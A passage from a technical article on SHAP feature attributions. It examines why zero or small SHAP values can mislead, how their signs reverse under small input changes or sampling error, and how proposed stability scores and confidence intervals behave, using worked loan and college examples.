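The reply also explains why irrelevant features receive credit. In the college example, studying science is irrelevant to an honours student's prediction. But it helps explain why her prediction is below the average of 1.42, because the high predictions that raise the average are all for arts students.

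A feature can have a SHAP value of zero even though changing it would change the prediction. In the two-feature example, changing either feature alters the output, and in the college example, so does removing the student's honours status. These features matter without any special definition of relevance. It is correct to read the zeros as average contributions, but someone who uses them to decide which features could change the prediction will miss features like these.

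### Scores redesigned to follow relevance

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the fault lies in what the Shapley formula averages, not in the formula itself. They keep the formula but replace *v*(*S*), the average output when the features in *S* are known, with a function that is 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For a regression model, the analyst must also choose how close two outputs have to be to count as the same.

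In the two-feature example, the new *v* stays at 0 until both features are known. Whichever feature joins second contributes 1, so each scores 0.5. In the college example, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0. The paper proves that a feature's new score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant, which removes the faults it lists.

The new scores lose other information. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and they always sum to 1, however unusual the prediction is. For the loan applicant with an income of 51 and three late payments, if outputs within 0.1 of each other count as the same, neither feature alone guarantees the output, so each gets 0.5. The ordinary SHAP values are +0.05 for income and −1.2 for late payments, which show that the late payments account for nearly all of the difference from the average.

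The new scores can also be harder to compute. For some types of Boolean circuit, ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently, but computing the new scores is provably NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no efficient general method exists.

A milder version sets *v*(*S*) to the proportion of inputs that keep the same prediction when the features in *S* are fixed. In the paper's tests on six small decision trees with 16 or 24 possible inputs each, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for between 4 and 15 inputs per tree, and the modified version never did. But this version doesn't have the same guarantee. For a yes-or-no classifier whose prediction is 1, the proportion of inputs with that prediction equals the average output, so feature A in the three-feature example would still score zero.

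Létoffé and colleagues also offer nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the stricter scores. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so an untested input could violate it. In their 2026 overview, they compare its ranking of the top five features with SHAP's, using a measure on which 1 means identical. The average similarity ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers to 0 for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. This disagreement, which they present as evidence against SHAP, is weak evidence because two tools that estimate different quantities would often disagree even if both worked perfectly.

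### Interaction values

Analysts who want to keep ordinary SHAP values can look for cancellation directly. An interaction value measures how much one feature's contribution changes when another feature becomes known. For features *i* and *j*, it is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{(|F|-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the contribution of *i* when *j* is known minus its contribution when *j* is unknown. The fraction is again a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The two-feature example has no other features, so the sum has a single term: 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1. A therefore contributes 1 more when B is known than when B is unknown.

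The standard SHAP package can compute interaction values for tree models. It splits each interaction equally between the two features and reports the rest of a feature's SHAP value as its main effect. A has a main effect of −0.5 and an interaction share of +0.5. In the loan model, an applicant with an average income also has a SHAP value of zero for income, but the main effect and the interaction are both zero. The breakdown therefore shows whether a zero comes from cancellation or from an average input.

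Pairwise interaction values can also cancel out. For example, a model could have three yes-or-no features and an output that depends only on how many of them equal 1: 0 for none, 26 for one, 16 for two and 18 for three. If each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, the base value is 18. The prediction is also 18 when all three features equal 1. In that case, each feature contributes +1 if its value becomes known first, −2 if second and +1 if third, so every SHAP value is zero. The interaction between any two features is −3 when the third is unknown and +3 when it is known, which also averages to zero. All the SHAP and pairwise interaction values are therefore zero, although changing any one feature to 0 lowers the output to 16.

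Three-way interaction values would detect this case, but the number of combinations rises quickly. Thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

### Shapley residuals

In *Shapley residuals* (2021), Kumar and the same co-authors measure how much a SHAP value leaves out by reducing a feature's contributions to one number. Their method treats each coalition as a point and draws a line between any two coalitions that differ by one feature. To analyse feature A, it labels each line where A joins with A's contribution, and all other lines with zero.

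It then assigns a number to each coalition, with zero for the empty one, so that the difference between the two coalitions joined by each line matches the value written on that line. The numbers can match every line exactly only if A contributes the same amount to every coalition. Otherwise, the method chooses the numbers that minimise the sum of the squared mismatches. The number for the full coalition is A's SHAP value, and the remaining mismatches are A's Shapley residual.

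For the two-feature example, the best numbers are 0 for the empty coalition, −0.25 for A alone, −0.25 for B alone and 0 for both. The mismatches are:

| Step | Written on the line | Best fit | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A joins after B | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| B joins first | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| B joins after A | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The squared mismatches sum to 0.25, and the size of the residual is the square root of that sum, 0.5. In the loan model, the SHAP value of income is also zero for an applicant with an average income, but the residual is zero too, because income contributes nothing to any coalition.

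With two features, the residual's size is always half the absolute interaction value, so it adds no information. It can detect effects that the interaction values miss when there are three or more features, because squared mismatches cannot cancel. In the three-feature model where all pairwise interaction values are zero, each feature has a residual of about 2.4.

Computing the residual exactly requires the average output for every coalition, which is impractical for models with many features. If the explainer samples feature orders, an analyst can instead save a feature's individual contributions and look at their spread, which takes less computation. In the two-feature example, the sample for A would contain a mixture of −0.5 and +0.5, while the sample for the average income would contain only zeros.

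A SHAP value can be a reasonable summary even when the spread or residual is large. A feature that contributes between 8 and 12 to every coalition has a larger residual than A does in the two-feature example, but an average of about 10 describes it reasonably well. Contributions that have opposite signs and are large compared with their average are a clearer warning.

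## How a small input change reverses the sign

A slight change in the input can reverse the sign of a SHAP value if the value is small relative to how fast it changes with the input.

### How far the input can move before the sign changes

Suppose a feature's SHAP value changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the input. Its sign can't reverse until the value reaches zero, which requires the input to move by at least the value's magnitude divided by *L*.

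In the loan model, the SHAP value of income is 0.05 × (income − 50), with income in thousands, so its sign reverses when income crosses 50. For an applicant with an income of 51, the value is +0.05 and becomes negative if income falls by more than 1 thousand. For an applicant with an income of 74, the value is +1.2, and income would have to fall by more than 24 thousand to make it negative. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value changes sign when the feature crosses its average.

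The argument is right that if two SHAP values change equally fast with their inputs, the smaller one is closer to reversing. But a small value that changes slowly can be a long way from reversing. Suppose the lender's model also includes years at the current address, with a weight of 0.005 and an average of 10 years. An applicant with 20 years gets a SHAP value of +0.05, the same as for an income of 51, but the input would have to fall by 10 years to bring that value to zero.

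A change larger than the safe distance does not always reverse the sign. The applicant with an income of 51 could gain any amount without reversing it, because only a fall moves the income towards the average. Few applicants are this close to the average. If incomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, about 4% of applicants are within one thousand of it.

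The same limit applies when a SHAP value changes sign. Its magnitudes before and after add up to the total change, which is at most *L* times the distance the input moved. If *L* is modest, a small input change can therefore reverse the sign only when the value is small both before and after. For example, a fall of two thousand in income can take income's SHAP value from +0.05 to −0.05, but not to −1.2.

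### What the loan applicant's reversal reports

Take the applicant with an income of 51 and three late payments, and lower the income to 49:

| | Income of 51 | Income of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Chance of repayment | 44% | 41% |
| SHAP value of income | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| SHAP value of late payments | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Effect of another thousand of income | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The model treats income the same way in both columns. The sign reverses because 51 is above the average income and 49 is below it. An explainer that kept income's value at +0.05 would be wrong, since the values would sum to −1.15 but the score is 1.25 below the base value.

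The reversal can still mislead someone who takes the sign for the direction of the feature's effect. At an income of 49, that reader would conclude that earning more would lower the score, when every extra thousand raises it by 0.05. The reader has misinterpreted the sign, which is just as easy to do when the value is large. An applicant with an income of 20 has a SHAP value of −1.5 for income, and earning more would raise that applicant's score too.

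In a model with interactions, a feature's SHAP value can change sign when only another feature changes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, *x* and *y*, that each average zero. Each feature's SHAP value is then half the product. With *x* = 10 and *y* = 0.1, the output is 1 and both values are +0.5. Lowering *y* to −0.1 changes the output to −1 and both values to −0.5. The effect of *x* has also reversed, since increasing *x* raises the output when *y* is positive and lowers it when *y* is negative. Both this sign change and the loan applicant's are faithful to the model, but only this one involves a change in the direction of a feature's effect.

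### A limit on how fast SHAP values change

For a complicated model, nobody can read *L* off a formula. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive a limit from the model's own Lipschitz constant. For interventional SHAP values, they prove that

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\;\le\;2\sqrt{d}\;\Lambda\;\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here *x* and *x′* are two inputs, φ is the list of SHAP values, *d* is the number of features and Λ is the model's Lipschitz constant. The double bars stand for straight-line distance.

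If a model's output can change by at most Λ per unit of input, the average output for any coalition of features has the same limit. A feature's contribution to a coalition is the difference between two such averages, so it can change by at most 2Λ per unit of input. A SHAP value is a weighted average of these contributions, so it has the same 2Λ limit. Measuring the change in all *d* SHAP values as a single distance multiplies the limit by √*d*, but the sign of one SHAP value depends only on the 2Λ limit. That sign can't change if the input moves by less than the SHAP value's magnitude divided by 2Λ.

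The guaranteed distance can be far shorter than the true one. The loan model's Lipschitz constant is √(0.05² + 0.6²), or about 0.60, almost entirely because of late payments. For an income of 51, the guaranteed distance is 0.05 / 1.20, or about 0.042 thousand, but the true distance is 1 thousand. The guarantee also depends on the units. If the lender measures each feature in standard deviations, taking 20 for income and 1 for late payments, the constant becomes 1.17 and the guaranteed distance becomes 0.43 thousand, ten times as long for the same model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often overly conservative, because they use the model's steepest slope anywhere.

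For conditional SHAP, Λ + 2*BM* replaces Λ. *B* is the output's largest absolute value, and *M* limits how fast the likely values of the absent features change as the known ones change. *M* is zero if the features are independent. For two standardised, normally distributed features, the formula gives *M* ≈ 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and *M* ≈ 5.0 at 0.99. If a classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the extra term 2*BM* is about 1.2 at the lower correlation and 10 at the higher one. When features are strongly correlated, a slight change in one can greatly change what the explainer infers about the other, which can reverse the sign of a SHAP value even if the model is smooth.

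Switching to a similar attribution method would not improve the guarantee, because the factor of 2√*d* is the same for every method in their analysis that keeps a feature's score between its smallest and largest contributions. This includes the simplest method, which removes one feature and records the change in output. They conclude that an attribution's robustness in some sense reduces to the model's robustness.

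A developer can make the model smoother by training it with stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights. When Lin and colleagues did this with neural networks, slight input changes moved the Shapley values less, both on a wine-quality dataset and on images of handwritten digits. But the sign may still reverse as often, because the values may shrink as well. If the lender divided every weight in the loan model by ten, income's value would be +0.005 at 51 and would change by 0.005 per thousand, so it would still reverse at 50.

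### Models that jump

The theorem assumes that one Lipschitz constant *L* holds for every input. That is reasonable for most neural networks but not for decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds. In the earlier model that outputs 1 for incomes above 30 and 0 otherwise, income's SHAP value is +0.2 just above the threshold and −0.8 just below it. An arbitrarily small change in income can therefore change the SHAP value by 1.0, so no finite *L* exists.

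A negligible change in the input can turn a small SHAP value into a large one of the opposite sign. This is the most alarming form of reversal, but it is faithful to the model, because the prediction falls from 1 to 0.

The SHAP values of a tree-based model can't change until some feature crosses a threshold that a tree uses. For an applicant with an income of 51 thousand, the value stays at exactly +0.2 until the income has fallen by 21 thousand. Anyone with access to the trees can look up the nearest threshold. In a model with many trees, that threshold may be very close, but each jump may also be small. If a forest averages the probabilities from 200 trees, crossing a threshold in one of them moves the output by at most 0.005.

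The threshold doesn't have to affect the current prediction. In the college example, switching the honours student's subject from science to arts leaves her prediction at 1, but her SHAP values change considerably:

| Feature | Studies science | Studies arts |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | −1.63 |
| Urban household | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| Subject | −0.50 | +1.00 |

Both columns sum to −0.42, the difference between her prediction and the base value. The value for subject changes sign because the Shapley formula includes coalitions in which her honours status is unknown. Without honours, an urban student who studies science gets a prediction of 0 and one who studies arts gets 7. Honours status, whose value was zero, now has the largest value in the explanation.

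Switching a student's subject is not a small change, but if the tree split students by test score instead, a one-point difference could have the same effect. A critic could fairly object that such an explanation is a poor guide to this student's prediction, since her subject doesn't affect it. But even if her prediction stays the same, the model may behave differently across the combinations of features that SHAP averages.

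### Nearness to a decision boundary

The point at which a SHAP value changes sign is different from a classifier's decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Suppose the lender approves applicants with scores above zero, so an applicant with three late payments needs an income of more than 56. If that applicant's income rises from 55 to 57, the decision changes, but income's SHAP value stays positive, going from +0.25 to +0.35. The SHAP value changes sign at an income of 50, where the decision stays the same.

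The boundary matters because outputs often change fastest there. If an analyst explains the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the output jumps at the boundary, as a tree's output does at a threshold. If the analyst explains the probability instead, the output changes gradually, but still fastest around 50%, where this lender's boundary lies.

The boundary's shape also matters. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium intake and receive the same diagnosis from a model. Near a winding boundary, the most important feature differs between the two patients, while near a smoother one it is the same. The example measures importance by the model's slope, but the same problem applies to other explanations that depend on how the model behaves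 nearby.

Their method estimates how uncertain an explanation is. It samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distance between them along the boundary, which is longer than the straight-line distance if the boundary winds. Where the boundary is complex, the method treats the explanations of nearby inputs as less informative about each other. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at one input from its values at others and gives a variance for each prediction. This variance is the uncertainty estimate. Error from the explainer's own sampling is a separate term, which an analyst can omit if the explainer is exact. Unlike most stability scores, the method therefore distinguishes a noisy explainer from a complicated model.

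The uncertainty also doesn't depend on the size of the attribution, because the formula for the variance contains the inputs, the boundary and the explainer's noise, but not the attributions. With exact SHAP values and the same settings for each feature, income's +0.05 and late payments' −1.2 would have equal uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.1 would then leave the sign of income's value in doubt but not that of late payments. The +0.05 could still be correct, because Hill and colleagues measure how well other explanations predict this one, and an exact explanation can be hard to predict.

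### Scores that depend on size

Some scores that researchers use to summarise stability make small SHAP values look fragile because they divide the change in a value by its original size. Suppose two applicants with incomes of 51,000 and 74,000 each lose 2,000. Because the model is linear, income's SHAP value falls by 0.1 for both, from 0.05 to −0.05 for the first and from 1.2 to 1.1 for the second. The same drop counts as a 200% change for the first applicant but only about 8% for the second.

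*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses percentages of this kind. Its relative input stability measure divides the change in each feature's attribution by the original attribution, combines the results across features, and divides by the relative change in the input. The score is the largest result over many slightly altered inputs that keep the same predicted class, so a higher score means less stability. If the applicant who starts from 51 loses two thousand, the ratio is 2.0 / 0.039 = 51. For the applicant who starts from 74, it is 0.083 / 0.027 = 3.1. For an applicant who starts from 50.1, it would be 501. At exactly 50, the formula divides by zero, because its safeguard against zero denominators covers the change in the input but not the original attribution.

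The score uses percentages so that methods whose attributions have very different ranges can be compared. Dividing by the size of the whole explanation would also allow this comparison, without letting one near-zero feature dominate the score.

They have a better answer to the other difficulty, that the model itself may have changed. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour differs, and propose two more measures. One compares the change in the explanation with the change in a neural network's internal representation, and the other with the change in the output. Both still divide by the original attribution, so the output version gives 20 for the applicant who starts from 51 and 0.83 for the one who starts from 74, although the score falls by 0.1 for each.

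Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods, including SHAP, on three datasets about credit, bail and income. For each dataset and model, they took 100 people and altered each person's data 50 times. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slopes over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the representation and output scores, by 12.7% on average. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the other methods' attributions moved further or started closer to zero.

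The *Credibility Index via Explanation Stability*, or CIES, divides only once, by the size of the whole explanation. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, designed it for business users, who mostly care about the top few reasons for a prediction. It gives the largest SHAP value a weight of 1, the next a weight of 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The score is

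$$\text{CIES}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average weighted change in the SHAP values}}{\text{weighted size of the original SHAP values}}\right)$$

A score of 1 means nothing changed, and a score of 0 means the change was at least as large as the explanation.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines an Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) as 1 / (1 + drift), which doesn't divide by size. Drift is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations for slightly altered inputs. The table applies the three scores to loan applicants whose income falls by two thousand. That fall is the only alteration, and drift is the straight-line distance between the explanations before and after it.

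| Applicant | Income's SHAP value | Relative input stability (lower is more stable) | CIES (higher is more stable) | ERI (higher is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 51, one late payment | +0.05 to −0.05 | undefined | 0 | 0.91 |
| Income of 51, three late payments | +0.05 to −0.05 | 51 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Income of 74, two late payments | +1.20 to +1.10 | 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The applicant with one late payment has a low-magnitude explanation, with SHAP values of +0.05 and 0, and gets the worst possible CIES. The relative score is undefined for this applicant because the SHAP value of late payments is zero. With three late payments, the same reversal barely affects the score because late payments dominate the explanation. The model is the same linear function for all three applicants, so a low CIES for a low-magnitude explanation is not evidence that the explanation misrepresents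 the model.

ERI treats the three applicants alike, but it has the opposite bias. If an explanation's four SHAP values are all 0.005 and all change sign, the drift is only 0.02 and the score is 0.98. ERI also depends on the units of the model's output. Multiplying the loan model's output by 100 would lower the score from 0.91 to 0.09 without changing any decision.

### CIES in boosted trees and forests

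Văduva and colleagues tested CIES on data about telephone customers, borrowers and employees. They trained four kinds of tree model, altered each of 100 test cases per model 20 times, and computed the SHAP values exactly. Random forests, which average independently trained trees, had a mean score of 0.927. Three kinds of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, had mean scores of 0.924 (CatBoost), 0.863 (LightGBM) and 0.848 (XGBoost). Some individual explanations scored much lower, and in one setting with the employee data, LightGBM's lowest score was 0.

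Their method of adding noise weakens the link between the score and the size of the SHAP values. After rescaling the numerical features, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3% of each feature's value. If the rescaling set every average to zero, as the usual method does, the noise hardly changed features close to their average. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP values would then change by about 2.4% on average whatever their size, and nearly every explanation would score about 0.98. This noise would almost never move a feature across its average, so it hardly tests the kind of reversal the loan applicant experienced.

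Văduva and colleagues also compared CIES with an older score based on the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfectly stable, random forests scored 0.839, but the boosted models scored 0.144 to 0.307. They attribute the gap to highly volatile SHAP values for one or two unimportant features in the boosted models. CIES gives such features little weight.

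If the results are right, they are direct evidence that small SHAP values can be fragile in boosted trees. But different units may explain part of the gap. The paper's pseudocode calls the standard tree explainer with its default output scale, which is probability for random forests and log-odds for boosted trees. Any change in log-odds is at least four times the corresponding change in probability. The older score does not correct for this, but CIES does, because dividing by the explanation's size cancels the units.

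They then asked whether CIES merely measures how stable the model's predictions are. The rank correlation between CIES and prediction stability was 0.72 for random forests, which they interpret as about 52% shared variance, and 0.33 to 0.44 for the boosted models, or 11% to 20%. They conclude that CIES captures information about the explanation beyond the stability of the predictions.

That information need not come from a fault in the explainer. The SHAP values were exact, so they could change only if the average output for some coalition changed. This can happen while the prediction stays the same, as it did for the honours student. Another of their results suggests that the model is the source. When they trained LightGBM with added synthetic examples of employees who had left, its average CIES fell from 0.936 to 0.700. Adding the examples changed the trees but not the explainer.

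### Whether the model changed too

In a stability test, a change in the model's behavior can look like a fault in the explainer if the test compares inputs that the model treats differently. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens with images. The model misclassified about half of the images altered with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when the limit was raised to 0.06, though the images still looked much like the original. Many of the attributions in such a test would therefore explain different decisions.

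To fix this, they count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the model gives the predicted class nearly the same score for both. They train an image generator to produce such inputs, then measure the average distance between the attributions. This distance is absolute, so the measure doesn't penalize an attribution for being small.

This is a fairer test of an explainer than adding noise, but it has two weaknesses. First, Kiourti and colleagues deliberately allow a large difference in the score in their experiments, so the model's confidence can change even if the class stays the same. Second, two inputs can get the same score for different reasons. In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 44 and one late payment scores 0.6, and so does an applicant with an income of 56 and two late payments. Income's SHAP value is correctly −0.3 for the first applicant and +0.3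 for the second.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, applied a simpler filter on a much larger scale. They compared the attributions for an original and an altered image only if the network's top class stayed the same. They used about 70,000 images from three datasets, four neural networks and four attribution methods. They altered each image in five ways: rotating it 15 degrees, shifting it 20 pixels, brightening it, adding noise and compressing it.

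On average, only 34.5% of pairs passed for noise and 30.9% for rotation, and about 1% or less passed for brightening, compression and shifting. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's average of 63.3% for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, since even the highest rates for the five alterations average only 41%. The low rates are also weak evidence about well-trained classifiers, because for one dataset the researchers replaced the networks' final layer without training it on the new images, and for another they enlarged tiny images to seven times their width.

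Among the pairs that passed, GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a network's slopes, was unstable. On ImageNet it scored 0.429 overall, on a scale where 1 means identical explanations, while Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, scored 0.722. GradientSHAP's published rank correlation was 0.570, but that figure is rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship. The ordinary correlation was 0.14. Only about seven of the 100 highest attributions in each image were in the same positions after the alteration.

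The filter removes the most obvious changes in the model's output, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that confidence can change a lot while the top class stays the same. When a geometric alteration such as rotation moves an object, a faithful explanation should follow it to its new position. But the two researchers compare the two sets of attributions pixel by pixel, so an explanation that follows the object gets a lower score. Grad-CAM may also score better largely because its coarse regions blur small shifts.

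Their benchmark also doesn't relate instability to magnitude. Two of its three measures use rankings, and the other rescales each set of attributions to run from 0 to 1, which removes their overall size. Small values can still affect the rank correlation. Each image has 150,528 attributions, and if most are close to zero, a tiny change that flips the sign of one can move it past thousands of others in the ranking. This can't explain the poor agreement on the 100 highest attributions, which suggests that those were unstable too.

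Käsbohrer and colleagues instead compare each input with ones that receive a different decision. They generate these counterfactuals with a program called DiCE from several random starting points, pool the results, remove duplicates and keep the nearest ones. Every explanation uses the same background data and log-odds scale, so neither can cause the explanations to shift. They test four fairness datasets with a logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of tree model. They compare how stable the explanations are across groups of people and identify the features that shift most.

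These shifts alone can't show that the explainer is at fault, because the sum rule sets a minimum for them. If the model decides at even odds, its log-odds must reach or cross zero to produce a counterfactual, so the SHAP values must shift in total by at least the size of the original log-odds. That minimum is 0.25 for the loan applicant with a score of −0.25 and 4 for an applicant with a score of −4, even though the loan model is equally smooth for both.

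This minimum does not depend on the size of the SHAP value. In the loan model, raising an income by 5 thousand always shifts income's SHAP value by 0.25, whether it starts at +0.05 or −1.5. But a group can appear to have less stable explanations simply because the model's predictions for its members are more confident. A reader needs the distances to the decision boundary to tell whether this has happened, and Käsbohrer and colleagues report them alongside the shifts.

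## Sampling error and the test against zero

An estimated SHAP value can also change sign between runs on the same model and input, because many explainers use random sampling. If the value is small compared with the explainer's typical error, its sign may be wrong. An analyst can estimate that error and so doesn't have to judge from the value's size alone.

### Where the error enters

To estimate income's SHAP value for the loan applicant, an explainer can draw a random feature order and one background example. It sets the features that come before income to the applicant's values and the rest, including income, to the example's values. It then switches income to the applicant's value and records the change in the model's output. The estimate is the average of many such changes.

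Both draws can introduce error. In the loan model, the order doesn't matter because the model has no interactions, but the choice of background example does. If the background example's income is *r* thousand, the change is 0.05 × (51 − *r*). Income has a standard deviation of 20, so these changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, while their average is only 0.05.

The order does matter in the earlier two-feature example, where A's contributions of −0.5 and +0.5 cancel. An odd number of random orders can't split evenly between the two, so the estimate is never zero. With the textbook software's 25 orders, it is at least 0.02 away from zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

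Kernel SHAP samples coalitions instead of orders, and its regression coefficients depend on which coalitions it draws. Exact explainers avoid both kinds of sampling error but still depend on the background data. If an analyst uses 100 rows from a training set of 40,000 as the background, even an exact explainer gives an estimate of the values that the full set would produce.

### Standard errors and intervals

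The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from run to run. For an average of *N* independent changes with a standard deviation of *s*, it is *s*/√*N*, and the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar\phi\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where φ̄ is the estimated SHAP value. Over many runs, about 95% of these intervals contain the exact value, provided that *N* is large enough for the estimates to follow a normal distribution.

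With 625 background examples, the standard error of income's SHAP value is 1.0/√625 = 0.04. The exact value, 0.05, is 1.25 standard errors above zero, so about 11% of runs give income a negative value.

| Background examples | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval | Runs with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.196 | 31% |
| 625 | 0.040 | 0.078 | 11% |
| 1,537 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 2.5% |
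| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | almost none |

The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the interval's half-width from 0.078 to 0.05 takes about 2.5 times as many examples. Even then, the interval excludes zero only if the estimate is above 0.05, which happens in about half of the runs. To exclude zero in 80% of runs, the lender would need about 3,100 examples.

The same standard error of 0.04 would make no practical difference to the result for late payments. Their SHAP value of −1.2 would be 30 standard errors below zero, with an interval from about −1.28 to −1.12.

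Merrick and Taly show how to get confidence intervals for SHAP values from any model. They prove that an interventional SHAP value is the average of the Shapley values from comparing the input with each background example separately. The spread of these values gives the standard error without further model evaluations. If the exact values would take too long to compute, the analyst can draw new random feature orders for each background example. The spread then reflects the error from sampling both the background examples and the orders.

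They apply this to a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. With 100 background examples, the time of day got a value of −10 rentals, with an interval of −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate almost certainly had the wrong sign. At the time, the official Kernel SHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 background examples, although 100 was far too few here.

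### When the interval contains zero

An interval that contains zero means the sample is too small to determine the sign of the SHAP value. It doesn't show that the value is zero, since an interval from −36 to 15 is also compatible with −30. It also doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. In the bicycle example, the SHAP value for time of day averaged only about 3 rentals over the full test set, but it was the largest of any feature in more than 60% of the single-example comparisons. The first interval implies that those single-example values had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals.

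The cancellation here is between background examples, not coalitions. More sampling reduces the standard error but not the spread of the values for individual background examples, so Merrick and Taly recommend checking that spread before relying on the average.

When an explainer averages individual changes in the model's output, a wide interval around zero is evidence that the model uses the feature. If the model ignored the feature, every change would be exactly zero and the interval would have no width. This doesn't hold for Kernel SHAP when it samples only some coalitions, because the regression can assign an unused feature some of the error from other features.

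An interval of zero width doesn't prove that a feature is unused. In the earlier example where 1% of applicants have been bankrupt, the single-example values for someone without a bankruptcy are 0 for 99% of the background data and +3 for the rest. A sample of 100 contains no bankrupt applicant 37% of the time. When that happens, the estimate and the standard error are both zero, even though bankruptcy has the largest weight in the model.

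To show that a SHAP value is negligible, an analyst has to decide in advance how large a negligible value can be, then check that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. If income's estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, so the analyst can't conclude that the value is below 0.1.

These intervals also apply to one feature at a time. If 30 features in an explanation have exact values of zero but their estimates vary, then on average 1.5 of their 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance.

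### Credible intervals in BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, offer intervals designed for Kernel SHAP. Their method, BayesSHAP, uses the same kind of weighted regression but starts with a probability distribution for the coefficients, centred on zero, and updates it using the model's outputs on the sampled coalitions. If the regression's assumptions hold, a 95% credible interval contains the coefficient with 95% probability.

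One assumption is that the gaps between the model's outputs and the fitted regression are normally distributed noise. When the background data are fixed, these gaps come from interactions in the model and aren't random, so the 95% figure is approximate. The starting distribution also pulls estimates towards zero, but less so as the sample grows.

The intervals account for error from sampling coalitions, but not for error from the choice of a fixed set of background examples. If the background sample has an average income of 52, BayesSHAP would give income's value the wrong sign. With enough coalitions, the interval around that value would also be very narrow, because the regression fits the loan model's outputs perfectly.

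BayesSHAP can also estimate how many more coalitions an analyst needs. The total required is inversely proportional to the square of the desired interval width. If a pilot run of 200 coalitions gives a half-width of 0.10, a half-width of 0.05 takes about 800, so the analyst needs about 600 more. Slack and colleagues call the target in their formula the interval's width, but their derivation uses it as the half-width. They also propose choosing coalitions for which the current explanation's predictions are least certain, which made the process up to twice as fast.

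### A median test on noisy inputs

The median test in *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) doesn't require a normal distribution. The method, MeTFA, adds random noise to the input several times, explains each noisy copy, and counts how many of each feature's scores exceed a threshold. If a feature's median score were at the threshold, each score would have an even chance of exceeding it.

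With ten copies, nine or more scores would exceed the threshold by chance only about 1% of the time, so the method classes a feature with that many as important. It classes a feature with at most one score above the threshold as unimportant, and any other feature as "undecided". A test at the 5% level needs at least five copies, and with only five, all the scores must fall on the same side of the threshold.

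An analyst could adapt this to test a SHAP value's sign by setting the threshold to zero. But the guarantee applies to the median over noisy inputs, not to the value for the original input. Suppose an exact explainer computes income's SHAP value for the loan applicant, and the noise has a standard deviation of one thousand. Income stays above its average in 84% of the noisy copies, so a test with ten copies would confirm a positive sign only about half the time. Because the explainer has no sampling error, an "undecided" result would come entirely from the noise added to the input.

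Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA on five image explainers and one text explainer, none of which was SHAP. For one image explainer, they averaged the scores within MeTFA's confidence interval, which reduced the standard deviation across noisy images from 0.116 to about 0.05. Averaging ten explanations would produce much of that improvement without the test.

### Tests of rank

People often care more about which features rank highest than about their exact SHAP values. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether an estimated order is correct. One procedure compares the top feature with all the others. If it is significantly ahead of all of them, the procedure moves on to the second feature, and so on until a comparison fails. Another checks only whether the top features belong in the top group, in any order. Both keep the probability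 of an error below a limit the user chooses, such as 5%.

In the simplest case, the test compares a feature with the next one down, and the gap between their magnitudes must exceed 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. If late payments and income both have a standard error of 0.04, the required gap is 0.11. Their magnitudes differ by 1.15, so the test would confirm that late payments rank first even in a run that gave income the wrong sign.

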